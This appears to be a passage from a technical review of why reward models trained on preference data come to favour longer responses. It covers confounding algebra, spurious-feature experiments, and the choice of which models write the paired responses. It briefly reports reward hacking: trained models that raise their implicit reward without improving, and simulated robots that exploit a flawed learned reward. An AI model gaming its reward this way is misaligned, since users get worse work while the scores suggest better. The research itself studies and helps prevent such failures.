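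Pairs in which both answers are correct give a more direct test, because a rater who cared only about correctness would choose between them at random. If the longer answer wins more often, raters value something besides correctness. That could be length or a clearer explanation, which a program that checks only the final answer would not detect.

Researchers can also introduce the difference in quality themselves. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models rate answers with deliberate flaws. The raters penalized factual errors less than excessive brevity. Because the flaws were known in advance, differences in generator strength cannot explain this result.

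Hu and colleagues split quality into two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in a response, which they estimate by its conditional entropy, a measure of how varied its content is given the prompt. They assume that the quality a rater perceives grows with the sum of the two, and that length affects perceived quality mainly because longer responses tend to contain more information.

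To test this, they used prompts to change one part at a time in GPT-4's responses, which GPT-4 also judged. Pasting the same response three times tripled its length but added no information, and it lost to the original more often than it won. Responses padded with broad, unrelated detail also lost clearly when their information mass was close to the original's. Asking for more detail raised information mass, and the win rate rose to 65.8%. Asking for brevity lowered both, and the win rate fell to 16.0%.

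These results are evidence against the idea that the judge simply rewards length. It could still have a mild preference for longer responses, because penalties for repetition and irrelevance could outweigh a small bonus for length. Entropy also doesn't measure whether the extra information is true or useful. The 25 human raters, who worked in technology, mostly agreed with the judge. They chose the detailed responses 61.6% of the time and the concise ones 10.8%.

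Hu and colleagues then compared each response with a GPT-4 reference answer from the same 200-word band. The human win rate for detailed responses fell to 56.0%, so they lost about half of their lead. But longer reference answers contain more information as well as more words, and either could explain the drop.

The same caution applies to their test of ten reward models. All ten scored the detailed responses highest and the concise ones lowest. Hu and colleagues call this length bias, but people ranked the three kinds of response in the same order, and so would a reward model that tracked useful content. Rewriting a response to change only its length would test for length bias more directly.

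### What a dataset must record

All of these regressions require knowing which model generated each response. Many preference datasets keep only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, so the θ terms can't be estimated, even though length can still be measured from the text. However, the public dataset of 140,000 votes that LMArena uses to demonstrate its ranking software lists both models and the winner.

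The record for each response should include the exact model version, system prompt, temperature and token limit, because a generator includes its prompt and sampling settings as well as its model. If a developer told one copy of a model to be thorough and another to be brief, and the record listed both under one name, they would share the same θ, and the estimate of γ would include any difference in quality between them. The record should also show whether the response was cut off and whether it was the best or worst of several drafts, and if so, how many drafts there were.

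Rater identities are useful too, although few public datasets have them. MultiPref, with 227 raters, is an exception. Ferrara and colleagues show that differences in raters' biases can be estimated from their votes if enough of them judged the same pairs. In a test with 60 simulated raters biased towards certain names in a response's signature, the estimates correlated with the true biases at 0.95 and 0.98. If some raters favour long responses much more than others do on the same pairs, at least part of γ is due to taste.

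The record should also include the prompt's subject and any independent check of correctness. A developer can add a subject label or run a mathematics checker later, but usually can't work out which model wrote an unlabelled response.

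## Why correct labels still teach a reward model to favour length

A rater may have an answer key, a way to run the code or years of training in the subject, but the reward model must predict the rater's choice from the text alone. If the model estimates quality imperfectly and longer responses are usually better, length provides information about quality that its estimate lacks. A model that fits the labels well will therefore reward length, even if no rater favoured longer responses for their length.

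### Estimating quality from an imperfect reading

A constructed example shows how large this effect can be. For a response pair, let q be the quality of response A minus the quality of response B, and let ℓ be the same difference in length. Scale both so that their variance is 1, and call their correlation ρ. The rater is accurate and chooses A whenever q is above zero. The reward model doesn't have q. Its reading of the two texts gives

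s = q + error,

where the error averages zero, has variance τ² and is unrelated to quality or length. At τ² = 0 the model reads quality perfectly. At τ² = 1, half of the variance in s is error.

With only the length difference to go on, the best estimate of q is ρℓ. The reading s then differs from this estimate by s − ρℓ. Part of that surprise is real quality that length did not predict, with variance 1 − ρ², and the rest is misreading, with variance τ². The estimate should therefore move by the fraction of the surprise that is real:

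k = (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² + τ²).

This gives the best linear estimate of q:

ρℓ + k(s − ρℓ) = k·s + ρ(1 − k)·ℓ.

The weight on s is (1 − ρ²) / (1 + τ² − ρ²), and the weight on ℓ is ρτ² / (1 + τ² − ρ²).

With ρ = 0.5 and τ² = 1, the weights are 0.43 on s and 0.29 on length. If two responses are equally good, s averages zero, so a response that is one standard deviation longer scores 0.29 higher on average. The model has learned this length heuristic from entirely correct labels. If the model measures quality more accurately, with τ² = 0.25, the weights are 0.75 and 0.125. The weight on length is zero only if ρ is zero or the model measures quality perfectly.

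In the table, ρ stays at 0.5 while the misreading varies. The accuracies are calculated assuming that quality, length and error are all normally distributed. The last column shows results for the same weights on new pairs in which the longer response tends to be worse, with a correlation of −0.5.

| τ² | Weight on s | Weight on ℓ | Accuracy from s alone | Accuracy from s and ℓ | Accuracy from s and ℓ, correlation reversed |
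|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 85% | 86% | 84% |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 75% | 77% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 65% | 71% | 47% |

At τ² = 1, using length raises accuracy by two points on familiar pairs and lowers it by eight on the reversed ones. A developer who tests reward models on held-out pairs from the same generators will see only the gain, and will pick the model that uses length.

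Measured values of ρ and τ² are scarce, but published results allow a rough estimate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that two bell-curve quantities with correlation ρ have opposite signs with probability ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π. By this formula, the agreement of about 60% that *RRM* found for the length heuristic gives ρ = 0.31. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's test on truthfulness and instruction-following, described earlier, the accuracy of 69.3% with uncorrelated ratings would imply a τ² of about 2. The true figure is probably lower, because they labelled tied pairs at random and no model could predict those labels. Their reward model was also a small network on top of a frozen language model, and better ones exist. With ρ = 0.31 and τ² = 2, the weights would be 0.31 for quality and 0.21 for length.

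Statisticians call this problem residual confounding. Suppose coffee drinkers smoke more than other people, and a survey asks whether people smoke but not how much. Among those who say yes, the coffee drinkers may still be the heavier smokers. Coffee will then appear to harm the lungs even after researchers adjust for smoking, because the survey measured smoking poorly. In a reward model, quality is the poorly measured variable, like smoking, and length plays the role of coffee. If the model can't measure quality at all, its weight on length rises to ρ. This extreme case is omitted-variable bias, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn about when a reward model misses a feature that affects the reward.

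### What more pairs and better raters would change

The formula for the weights doesn't include the number of pairs. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion by a more general argument, which covers both DPO and reward models. They treat the score as a weighted sum of features and assume that score differences are small, which lets them solve for the weights that minimise the loss. For a reward model, the weights θ satisfy

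Σθ = 2μ,

where μ lists how far chosen responses exceed rejected ones on each feature, on average, and Σ lists the average product of every two feature differences.

The constructed example fits into this equation. If the chosen response leads by an average of a in quality, it also leads by a in s, because the misreadings average out, and by ρa in length. That gives

(1 + τ²)·θ_s + ρ·θ_ℓ = 2a

ρ·θ_s + θ_ℓ = 2ρa.

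The solution is 2a times the two weights derived above, so fitting the ordinary reward-model loss to correct labels gives the same ratio of quality weight to length weight. A follow-up paper, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), points out that μ and Σ depend only on the distribution the pairs come from, so adding more pairs from the same generators does not remove the weight on length.

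Better raters would not help either. Careless mistakes unrelated to length only reduce a, which scales both weights equally, so removing the mistakes would not change the ratio of the weights.

Moya and colleagues conclude that an irrelevant feature "generically" receives some weight if it correlates with a relevant one. The qualifier allows for exceptions. For example, the two equations above give a θ_ℓ of exactly zero when τ² = 0 and average length rises linearly with quality. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a blog post about the paper, omits the qualifier and says that such features get nonzero weight even with correct labels and unlimited data. That is right for a reward model that measures quality with error, but too strong for one that measures it perfectly.

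Moya and colleagues call reliance on an irrelevant feature benign while its correlation with quality holds. The reliance becomes harmful when that correlation changes, for instance because a language model has learned to add words without adding quality.

### Length is easier to learn than quality

Length might gain weight during training even if a reward model could measure quality perfectly. All scores start close together, and Moya and colleagues show that the first training step then changes each feature's weight in proportion to μ. In the constructed example, μ is a for quality and ρa for length, so with ρ = 0.5, length gains half as much weight as quality in the first step.

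Later steps undo this. As the weight on quality grows, it explains most of the labels, and the weight on length mainly causes errors on pairs in which the longer response is worse. In the linear equations with τ² = 0 and ρ = 0.5, the weight on length peaks when it is about 31% of the weight on quality, then decays to zero. The decay rate is proportional to 1 − ρ, so the decay takes about five times as long at ρ = 0.9.

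One of Moya and colleagues' simulations followed a similar path. It used 10,000 pairs with five relevant and five irrelevant features, and the labels depended only on the relevant ones. The weight on the irrelevant features rose above the predicted value and then slowly fell, but it was still too high after 15,000 steps. Developers often train a reward model for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting, so training may end before the weight on length has decayed.

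The problem gets worse if the network represents length more strongly than quality. If a feature's values inside the network are c times as large, each training step changes its weight c times as much, and each unit of weight moves the score c times as far. The feature's early influence on the score is therefore c² times as large. Hermann and colleagues varied this scaling in the experiments described earlier.

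Two studies of image recognition show how strongly a network can favour one cue over another. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, made small black-and-white images in three classes. Two cues identified the class: how a scatter of pixels was distributed over the image, and which combination of plus signs and crosses it contained. A network with 100 hidden units, trained on images with both cues, classified 97% of new images correctly. Its accuracy was 96% when images had only the scattered pixels, but 33%, the same as guessing, when they had only the symbols.

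The network could learn the symbols when the images contained nothing else, reaching 100% accuracy, but it needed an average of 849 passes through the data, compared with 95 for the pixel pattern alone. With both cues present, training finished after 46 passes, before the symbols could influence what the network learned.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) ran a broader version of this test. They built training sets in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the class perfectly, then tested the trained networks on images in which the cues disagreed. Three different kinds of network all relied on colour more than any other cue, and two of them used almost nothing else. When the researchers removed colour, the networks relied on size instead. They also found that far more of the possible networks rely on a simple cue than on a complex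 one, so training is more likely to produce a network that relies on a simple cue.

Length is also a simple cue, but these networks started from random weights. A reward model starts from a language model that has already learned a lot about facts, logic and style, so quality may be much easier for it to learn than the symbols were for Wolnitza and Dellen's network. Singhal and colleagues looked for the effect in real preference data by examining which training pairs are easy to learn.

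### When a capable model should learn quality itself

There is a good argument that a strong reward model should not learn to favour length. Its training data contain many pairs in which the shorter response won. A model that can tell good responses from bad will fit those pairs better by using quality alone, and training improves fit. On this view, the length heuristic is a weakness of small models and will disappear as they improve.

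Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out conditions under which the argument works. The features that the reward model extracts from the text must capture everything that affects the reward. In the constructed example, this means τ² = 0. The data must also have overlap. Completeness and brevity, for example, overlap poorly because few responses are both complete and succinct, so the data give little evidence of whether raters value completeness or brevity.

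Lack of overlap is a less serious problem than misreading, because more data can make up for it. If the model measures quality perfectly, pairs in which the longer response is worse will eventually show whether length or quality determines the labels. These make up about 14% of pairs at ρ = 0.9 and 33% at ρ = 0.5. In a linear fit, estimating the weights as precisely as with no correlation takes about five times as many pairs at ρ = 0.9, but only about 11% more at ρ = 0.31, the value that matches *RRM*'s 60% agreement.

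Ordinary datasets that mix many models may therefore have plenty of overlap overall, and their main problem is more likely misreading. But the overlap must also exist within each kind of prompt, and the long, bad responses must include ordinary padding as well as endless repetition.

In Wolnitza and Dellen's second experiment, overlap reduced the networks' reliance on a misleading cue but did not eliminate it. They gave 23% of the training images a pixel pattern from the wrong class, while keeping the symbols correct in every image. Accuracy on symbols alone then rose from 33% to between 73% and 86%, depending on the size of the network. On a test set with the same share of misleading patterns, the networks scored between 80% and 87%, whereas a network that had learned to use only the symbols would have scored 100%. The networks still relied partly on the pattern, even though the symbols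 were a perfect cue and the data contained thousands of images in which the two disagreed.

Whether a reward model can judge quality well enough depends on the gap between what it can check and what the rater could check. The gap may be small for grade-school mathematics, since a good model can follow every step. It is wider for a long program if the labels come from running the program and the reward model can only read it. Better reward models narrow the gap, but developers also keep giving them longer and harder responses to judge.

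### Tests with labels known to be right

The cleanest evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers wrote the true reward themselves. Tien and colleagues did this for simulated robots, with up to 52,326 pairs per task. Besides the feeding robot described earlier, they trained an arm to reach for a target and a robot to scratch an itch. The learned rewards agreed with 96.6% of unseen labels for reaching and 92.8% for scratching.

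| Task | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 10% | 82.7% |
| Scratching | 1.3% | 97% |

In the training data, faster joint movement was correlated with slightly higher reward. The reaching arm, trained on the learned reward, folded up and spun at high speed.

Another of their experiments is close to the case of misread quality. The labels depended partly on whether food reached the patient's mouth, but the researchers hid the food from the reward model. The robot trained on this reward brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in only 4% of trials. When the reward model could observe the food, the robot succeeded in 97%. The reward model that couldn't observe the food had put too much weight on the spoon's distance from the mouth, which is relevant to the task, and on three irrelevant features, a joint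 angle and two motor commands. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of trials without observing the food, so the learned reward caused the failure.

In the scratching task, the reward model misjudged quality even though its inputs included every measurement needed to work out whether the robot had scratched the itch. Neither more data nor a larger network made the robot succeed. Performance improved dramatically only when Tien and colleagues added a feature that directly indicated whether a scratch had occurred. Similarly, a reward model for text may receive every step of a proof but be unable to tell whether the steps are valid.

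In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) call it reward confusion when a model learns a reward that depends on the wrong one of two correlated features. "Offline" means that the reward model learns from behaviour recorded in advance. In some of their tasks, an agent carries a glass of water across a grid to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. The recorded agents usually stop at the goal, so still water predicts success, even though the water settles wherever an agent stops.

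Ordinary preference learning sometimes found the real goal in these tasks and sometimes the false one, depending on the random seed. In one task with lava to avoid, its average return over five runs was 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8. The researchers' method, which chooses the most informative behaviour to compare and ranks all of it, averaged 17.7 with a standard deviation of 2.0. With five runs per task, this is fairly weak evidence for the method. The spread under ordinary training is more informative, because it suggests that the data did not determine which goal the model learned.

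Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much overlap matters on text. In the HH-RLHF dataset, raters judged responses to one set of prompts for helpfulness and responses to another set for harmlessness. An extended version adds synthetic labels, so that each response pair has a label for both objectives. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar gave the reward model the objective for each pair and varied how often the type of prompt matched it. The table gives accuracy on mismatched cases, such as a harmlessness judgement on a prompt from the helpfulness set. The adversarial design penalises the network for internal features that reveal the type of prompt.

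| Training pairs with matching prompt and objective | Plain reward model | Adversarial design |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.5% |

With no mismatched pairs in training, both designs scored below 55% on mismatched cases, not far above chance, compared with 64% and 68% on matched cases. The adversarial design helped only when the data had some overlap. The labels came from both people and a model, so nobody knows how many are right, and the low scores may partly reflect bad labels.

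The closest match to the constructed example is an experiment by Moya and colleagues with a small neural network. A hidden quality variable decided which of two options was better. The network received a noisy version of that quality and cues that correlated with it, all scrambled by a random nonlinear function. When the researchers reversed the correlation at test time, the network picked the better option only about 25% of the time, much worse than chance. Increasing the training set from 2,000 pairs to 128,000 made no difference. The researchers also tried replacing a quarter of the training pairs with near-ties in quality, whose cues differed a lot but did not predict the randomly assigned labels. With enough data, this raised accuracy on the reversed pairs to about 70%.

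Moya and colleagues also tested a one-billion-parameter language model on choosing the better of two hotels from written descriptions. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Street number, lobby size and other irrelevant details correlated with the hotels' true value at 0.99 in training. After DPO on correct labels, the model chose the better hotel 92% of the time on pairs like those in training, 74% with the correlation removed and 64% with it reversed. The descriptions included all the relevant details, so missing information can't explain the drop. With a correlation of 0.99, an irrelevant detail would favour the worse hotel in only about one pair in twenty, and learning from so few pairs would be hard for a small model.

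These experiments, none of which is about length, show in settings as different as robot control and hotel descriptions that a learned reward can rely on the wrong feature even when the labels are correct and accuracy on held-out pairs is high. They also support two predictions of the algebra, that hiding part of what determines the label shifts weight onto correlated features and that adding more pairs of the same kind does not shift it back. Their effect sizes can't be applied to length, because several of the tests used correlations of 0.9 or more, while length and quality in ordinary preference data probably correlate much more weakly.

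No published experiment appears to combine a known true reward with a confound between length and quality, though one would not be hard to run. A researcher could sample answers to mathematics problems from a strong, wordy model and a weak, terse one, label the pairs with a program that checks the answers, and train reward models of several sizes on them. To measure the length heuristic, the researcher would compare each reward model's scores for correct answers that differ only in padding. If misreading causes the heuristic, it should weaken as the reward models get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and adding pairs should not affect it. If the heuristic arises because length is easier to learn, longer training on the same pairs should weaken it.

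## Drawing both responses from one model, or from many

A reward model will use length whenever length helps it predict quality in its training pairs. Developers can weaken the link between length and quality by changing which models write the responses, but two papers recommend opposite changes. Wang and colleagues got their safest models by training on pairs in which one model wrote both responses. Curci and colleagues got better results when they replaced a single pair of models with a larger pool.

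### What same-model pairing removes and what it leaves

As before, let q be the difference in quality between response A and response B, and ℓ the difference in length. Their covariance, which measures how far they move together, has two parts:

Cov(q, ℓ) = generator part + within-model part.

The generator part comes from the gap between the two models' average responses, and the within-model part comes from variation among each model's responses. Sampling both responses from one model sets the generator part to zero but doesn't change the within-model part. A model may write a thorough answer on one draw and a superficial one on the next, and the thorough answer may be longer and better.

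Suppose a strong model's responses are on average 0.6 units better and 0.8 units longer than a weak model's. The strong model is equally likely to be A or B, so the generator part is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Around these averages, q has a standard deviation of 0.8, ℓ has a standard deviation of 0.6, and their correlation is 0.1. The within-model part is therefore 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048.

The reward model reads quality with an error of variance τ², as in the earlier example. If C is the covariance and V_q and V_ℓ are the two variances, the best linear estimate of quality has

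weight on length / weight on quality = τ²C / (V_q V_ℓ − C²).

The table sets τ² = 1 and assumes that the two models' responses are equally varied.

| | Strong model against weak | One model twice |
|---|---|---|
| Generator part of C | 0.48 | 0 |
| Within-model part of C | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| V_q | 1 | 0.64 |
| V_ℓ | 1 | 0.36 |
| Pairs in which the longer response is better | 73% | 53% |
| Weight on length / weight on quality | 0.73 | 0.21 |

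Same-model pairing removes 91% of the covariance but only 71% of the relative weight on length. It also shrinks the differences in quality and length, so the reward model's errors are larger relative to the quality differences it is meant to measure.

### Measured correlations within one model

The correlation of 0.1 was an assumption, and measurements are scarce. In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) sampled five GPT-4o responses to each of 5,000 prompts and scored them with a reward model. Length and score correlated at 0.31 across all the responses. Some of that could come from prompts that draw both long answers and high scores, but the longest of the five responses got the top score on 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% by chance. If length and score follow bell curves, this implies a correlation of about 0.28 among responses to the same prompt.

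Yin and colleagues conclude that length is not the dominant factor in the scores, since the chosen responses were only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. That is fair, but length can still matter without being the dominant factor. With a within-model correlation of 0.28, the relative weight on length for same-model pairs in the example is 0.63, not 0.21.

The true correlation with quality could be higher or lower than 0.28. A reward model biased toward longer responses would have inflated the figure, while random scoring errors would have reduced it. The scores came from an eight-billion-parameter reward model in the Skywork series. On the RewardBench 2 benchmark, *One Bias After Another* reports rank correlations between length and reward of 0.27 for a Skywork model of that size and 0.37 for a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI. These correlations don't control for quality, so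 they can't show how much of the reward is bias.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) also found a link between length and ratings after adjusting for which model wrote each answer. It compared answers to the same medical question that were rated by the same AI judge. In one of its two datasets, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rubric score 0.59 points higher and a ranking 1.31 places better. Here too, a bias toward longer answers in the judges may explain part of the result.

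Reward models trained mostly on one model's responses can still favour length. Anthropic's HH-RLHF responses come mainly from a single model, yet *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier work showing that people tended to prefer the longer ones in the data. Shen and colleagues trained a reward model on this kind of data and used it to score 4,000 outputs from one language model, and longer outputs scored much higher. However, the labellers may have liked length, and differences between prompts may have contributed to the correlation.

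### Smaller quality differences and biased selection

Same-model pairing also makes the two responses closer in quality, so each label carries less information. In the example, a reward model that used only its estimate of quality would pick the better response about 71% of the time, down from 75%. The drop is larger if the strong and weak models differ more in quality.

Lee and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on pairs of answers to mathematics problems, all sampled from a four-billion-parameter model. They varied whether the chosen and rejected answers were correct. The trained model's accuracy rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. It rose most when the chosen answers were correct and the rejected answers were incorrect, but it also rose when these were reversed. The correctness of the answers therefore accounted for little of what the model learned from these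 pairs.

Developers often widen the quality gap between two responses from one model by sampling several and keeping the best and the worst. Huang and Goyal (2025) did this in *DCRM* with five responses per prompt. The average gap in reward was 0.017 when both responses came from Google's Gemma-2-9B and 0.021 when both came from Mistral-7B. Pairs with one response from each model had an average gap of 0.020 without this selection. The best and worst of five usually differ about twice as much as two random draws, so unselected same-model pairs would have had roughly half the gap of the cross-model pairs.

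If the selector is accurate, picking the best and worst responses does not increase the relative weight on length. Selecting on quality multiplies V_q and C by the same factor, and V_ℓ rises just enough to keep the ratio at 0.21. The longer response wins more often, as in the earlier example with eight drafts, but the quality differences also grow.

A selector biased toward length does pass that bias to a reward model trained on its choices. Suppose the selector judges quality perfectly but adds a bonus of 0.21 for each unit of length. The new reward model can measure length exactly but quality only roughly, so it learns the whole bonus while giving quality less weight. In the example, its relative weight on length is 0.75, slightly higher than with accurately labelled cross-model pairs. Same-model pairing can't remove a preference for length that comes from the labels, and most of the experiments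 below used AI judges or reward models to label at least some of the pairs.

### Self-generated pairs in safety training

Wang and colleagues compared ways of building pairs for six language models with seven or eight billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first trained each model on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. Then, separately for each scheme, they built pairs from 10,000 prompts and trained the model on them with DPO.

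With general prompts, the choice of scheme made little difference. For each of the six models, the average score on five benchmarks varied by no more than two points between schemes. Scores on individual benchmarks varied more. One Mistral model scored 0.50 on a test of truthfulness after training on pairs in which GPT-4o wrote the chosen response, but 0.39 after training on its own best and worst responses. On a test of general knowledge, it scored lower with GPT-4o's responses (0.37) than with its own (0.43).

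The differences were large with safety prompts. Wang and colleagues gave each trained model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The failure rate is the share of answers that scored 5. In the table, "own" means the model being trained wrote the response, and a reward model picked the best and worst.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Average failure rate | Range across six models |
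|---|---|---|---|
| Best of own | Worst of own | 14% | 1–29% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | 22% | 4–39% |
| Human choice in original dataset | Human rejection in original dataset | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best from the six models | Worst from the six models | 28% | 3–45% |
| GPT-4o's | Own | 54% | 30–66% |
| A larger model's | Own | 55% | 33–69% |
| Human choice in original dataset | Own | 57% | 31–69% |

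The average failure rate fell most when the chosen and rejected responses no longer each came from a fixed model. It was 54% when GPT-4o wrote every chosen response and the model under training wrote every rejected one, and 22% when a reward model could choose or reject a response from any of 11 models. Using only responses from the model under training lowered it by another eight points.

That last step is less certain. Self-generated pairs had the lower failure rate for all six models, but the difference for some was only two or three answers in 100. Wang and colleagues also used a cruder, keyword-based measure, and on that measure the 11-model pool did at least as well as self-generated pairs for every model.

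To see why the fixed pairings failed, Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's responses from the self-generated ones almost perfectly. DPO's training loss on these pairs dropped nearly to zero within the first few steps, yet the resulting models were unsafe. When both responses were self-generated, the classifier's scores overlapped and the loss fell slowly. Wang and colleagues infer that the models trained on GPT-4o's responses had learned to recognise a style. Across all the schemes, the safest models came from data that was moderately easy to separate. They suggest that if the responses are too hard to tell apart, the difference in safety may be too small or inconsistent to learn from.

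A large difference in quality can also make responses easy to separate, so easy separation doesn't prove that a model is using a shortcut. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, trained linear classifiers on language models' internal activations. Accuracy peaked above 75% on a dataset called Nectar and levelled off around 60% on HH-RLHF, where human raters agree only about 63% of the time. They interpret these results as a real preference signal. The case for a shortcut is stronger in Wang and colleagues' data because almost perfect separation coincided with poor safety.

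Wang and colleagues also tested whether length was the shortcut. They used the safety pairs mentioned earlier, which paired a human-chosen response with a self-generated one that was longer on average. After they matched the average lengths and retrained, the failure rate fell from 51% to 49%. Cleaning up stray formatting raised it to 60%, and keeping only pairs with equal relevance scores gave 53%.

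Average length was therefore not the main cause of the unsafe behaviour in this dataset. Length could still have played a smaller role, because it can predict the label within particular kinds of prompt even when the averages match. The test also measured harmful answers, not the trained model's preference for length, so the model could have come to rely more or less on length without the test detecting it.

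### A larger pool of models

Curci and colleagues kept the two responses in each pair from different models but varied which models they were. Their Proposition 2 extends the earlier formula for how well a single feature predicts the label. If p_c and p_r are the rates at which the chosen and rejected responses' generators show the feature, then across the dataset

accuracy = ½ + ½ |average of (p_c − p_r)|.

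The average is over all pairs, so differences in opposite directions cancel. Suppose that in half the pairs, the model behind the chosen response exceeds 300 words 80% of the time and the other model does so 30% of the time. In the remaining pairs, the rates are 30% and 70%. Labeling responses over 300 words as chosen and the rest as rejected would be 75% accurate in the first half, and the opposite rule would be 70% accurate in the second. Over the whole dataset, the first rule would be only 52.5% accurate.

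The proposition assumes that the labels depend only on qualities the developer wants. If the feature is also unrelated to those qualities across the pool, the average difference is zero and the feature's accuracy is 50%. This result covers only rules that treat every response alike. A reward model might instead recognise a model family by its style and learn to favour long responses from one family and short ones from another. Curci and colleagues similarly warn that pooling works only if the generators vary within each subject.

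Language models were trained on the datasets compared in the earlier table of lengths. Six models trained on the original data, which used many generators and an AI judge, all improved, by 0.5 to 3.8 points on average over seven benchmarks. When they were trained on pairs in which Qwen3 4B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B every rejected one, three of the six got worse and the other three improved less than they had on the original data.

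The models trained on single-pair data nevertheless fitted their labels better. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the chosen response the higher implicit reward, was about 27 points higher than on the original data. Curci and colleagues take high reward accuracy without better benchmark scores as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. They argue that the quality gap was the same in both datasets, but it may have changed when they regenerated the responses. A wider gap would also make the labels easier to fit, though it would not explain why the trained models did worse.

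The shortcut may not have been length. The training loss divided each response's reward by its length, which reduces length bias. The pairing of OLMo2 32B with OLMo2 1B had almost no length difference, and its average gain across four trained models was about 1.0 point, the best of any single pairing, compared with 2.5 for the original data. Removing the length difference may have helped, but most of the shortfall remained.

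Formatting is a more likely cause, since the style classifier described earlier ranked chosen responses above rejected ones 83% or 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models, without using length. Huang and Goyal always chose Gemma's response over Mistral's, and a Llama model trained on these pairs began using more emojis and bold text, while its average response shrank from 1,502 to 1,166 characters.

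Curci and colleagues then tried a pool of nine generators, again with no judge. They sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark score, drew each pair from two different tiers and labelled the response from the higher tier as chosen. The table gives the average change in benchmark score, in percentage points.

| Model trained | Average of five single pairings | Nine generators | Original data with AI judge |
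|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Three of the four models did better with nine generators than with one pair, mostly on an instruction-following test. None came close to its result on the original data. One likely reason is that models in the top tier still always write the chosen response and models in the bottom tier always write the rejected one, so only the middle tier appears on both sides. If the top tier writes longer responses than the bottom tier, length still predicts the label.

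The new pool also included some very weak models, so part of the gain may come from the wider gap in ability rather than from the number of models.

### Reconciling the two remedies

The two papers' findings conflict less than their advice suggests. Both papers found that fixed pairings work badly and that pools in which a judge picks the winner work much better. Wang and colleagues found a further gain from self-generated pairs, but only in safety. Curci and colleagues did not test self-generated pairs, and they measured general skills, on which Wang and colleagues' schemes hardly differed.

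Self-generated pairs remove the gap between generators and have the further advantage of training the model on the kind of text it already writes. Huang and Goyal's results help separate the two effects. They trained Llama-2-7B on several sets of pairs and measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, which was 12.6% before training.

| Source of the two responses | Selection | Win rate after training |
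|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B itself | Best and worst of five | 22.4% |
| Gemma | Best and worst of five | 15.9% |
| Mistral | Best and worst of five | 15.5% |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral | None, reward model labels the pair | 14.1% |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral | Largest reward gap among five from each | 16.2% |

With comparable selection, cross-model pairs did about as well as pairs from Gemma alone or Mistral alone. For the two other models Huang and Goyal trained, the cross-model result fell between the two same-model results. Drawing both responses from one model therefore made little difference to the win rate unless that model was the one being trained. *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual training, likewise found that pairs written by a different model improved scores by at most 1.7 points, much less than self-generated pairs did.

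The success of self-generated pairs in DPO is weak evidence that drawing both responses from one model removes a length heuristic. A separate reward model does not generate responses, though it may benefit from training on responses like those it will score.

For length, the better remedy depends on how length relates to ability across the available models. Suppose the pool in the constructed example contains many pairings, each with the same gaps of 0.6 in quality and 0.8 in length. If the stronger model is wordier in half of the pairings and terser in the other half, the generator part of the covariance is zero. The relative weight on length is then 0.05, lower than the 0.21 for same-model pairs, because the pool keeps the large differences in quality. If the stronger model is always wordier, the relative weight stays at 0.73 however many models the developer adds. Same-model pairing is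 better once the stronger model is wordier in more than about two thirds of the pairings.

Curci and colleagues acknowledge that pooling will not bring length's accuracy down to 50% if stronger models write longer answers in general, and that a larger pool does not obviously help. In the original dataset they used, the chosen response was longer in 55.3% of pairs. If length and quality follow bell curves and the judge was accurate, that implies a correlation of 0.16 and, with τ² = 1, a relative weight on length of 0.17. This pool was therefore about as good as same-model pairing in the constructed example. A pool mostly of families like Gemma2, whose larger model wrote the longer response in 87% of pairs, could be much worse. A developer can check for this before collecting any labels by comparing the models' average lengths and benchmark scores on each kind of prompt.

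## Matching and balancing pairs by length

A developer who already has labelled pairs can still choose which ones to train on. Length matching keeps a pair only if its two responses are equal or nearly equal in length. Length balancing keeps pairs of unequal length, but drops or reweights some of them until the longer response wins half the time at every length difference. Either method can bring length-heuristic agreement close to 50%, but they affect a reward model differently. Unlike matching, balancing takes account of which response won as well as length.

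### What exactly matched pairs leave open

Suppose that a reward model's score contains a term g that depends only on a response's length. If both responses in a pair have length L, the term drops out of the comparison:

[r(x, A) + g(L)] − [r(x, B) + g(L)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

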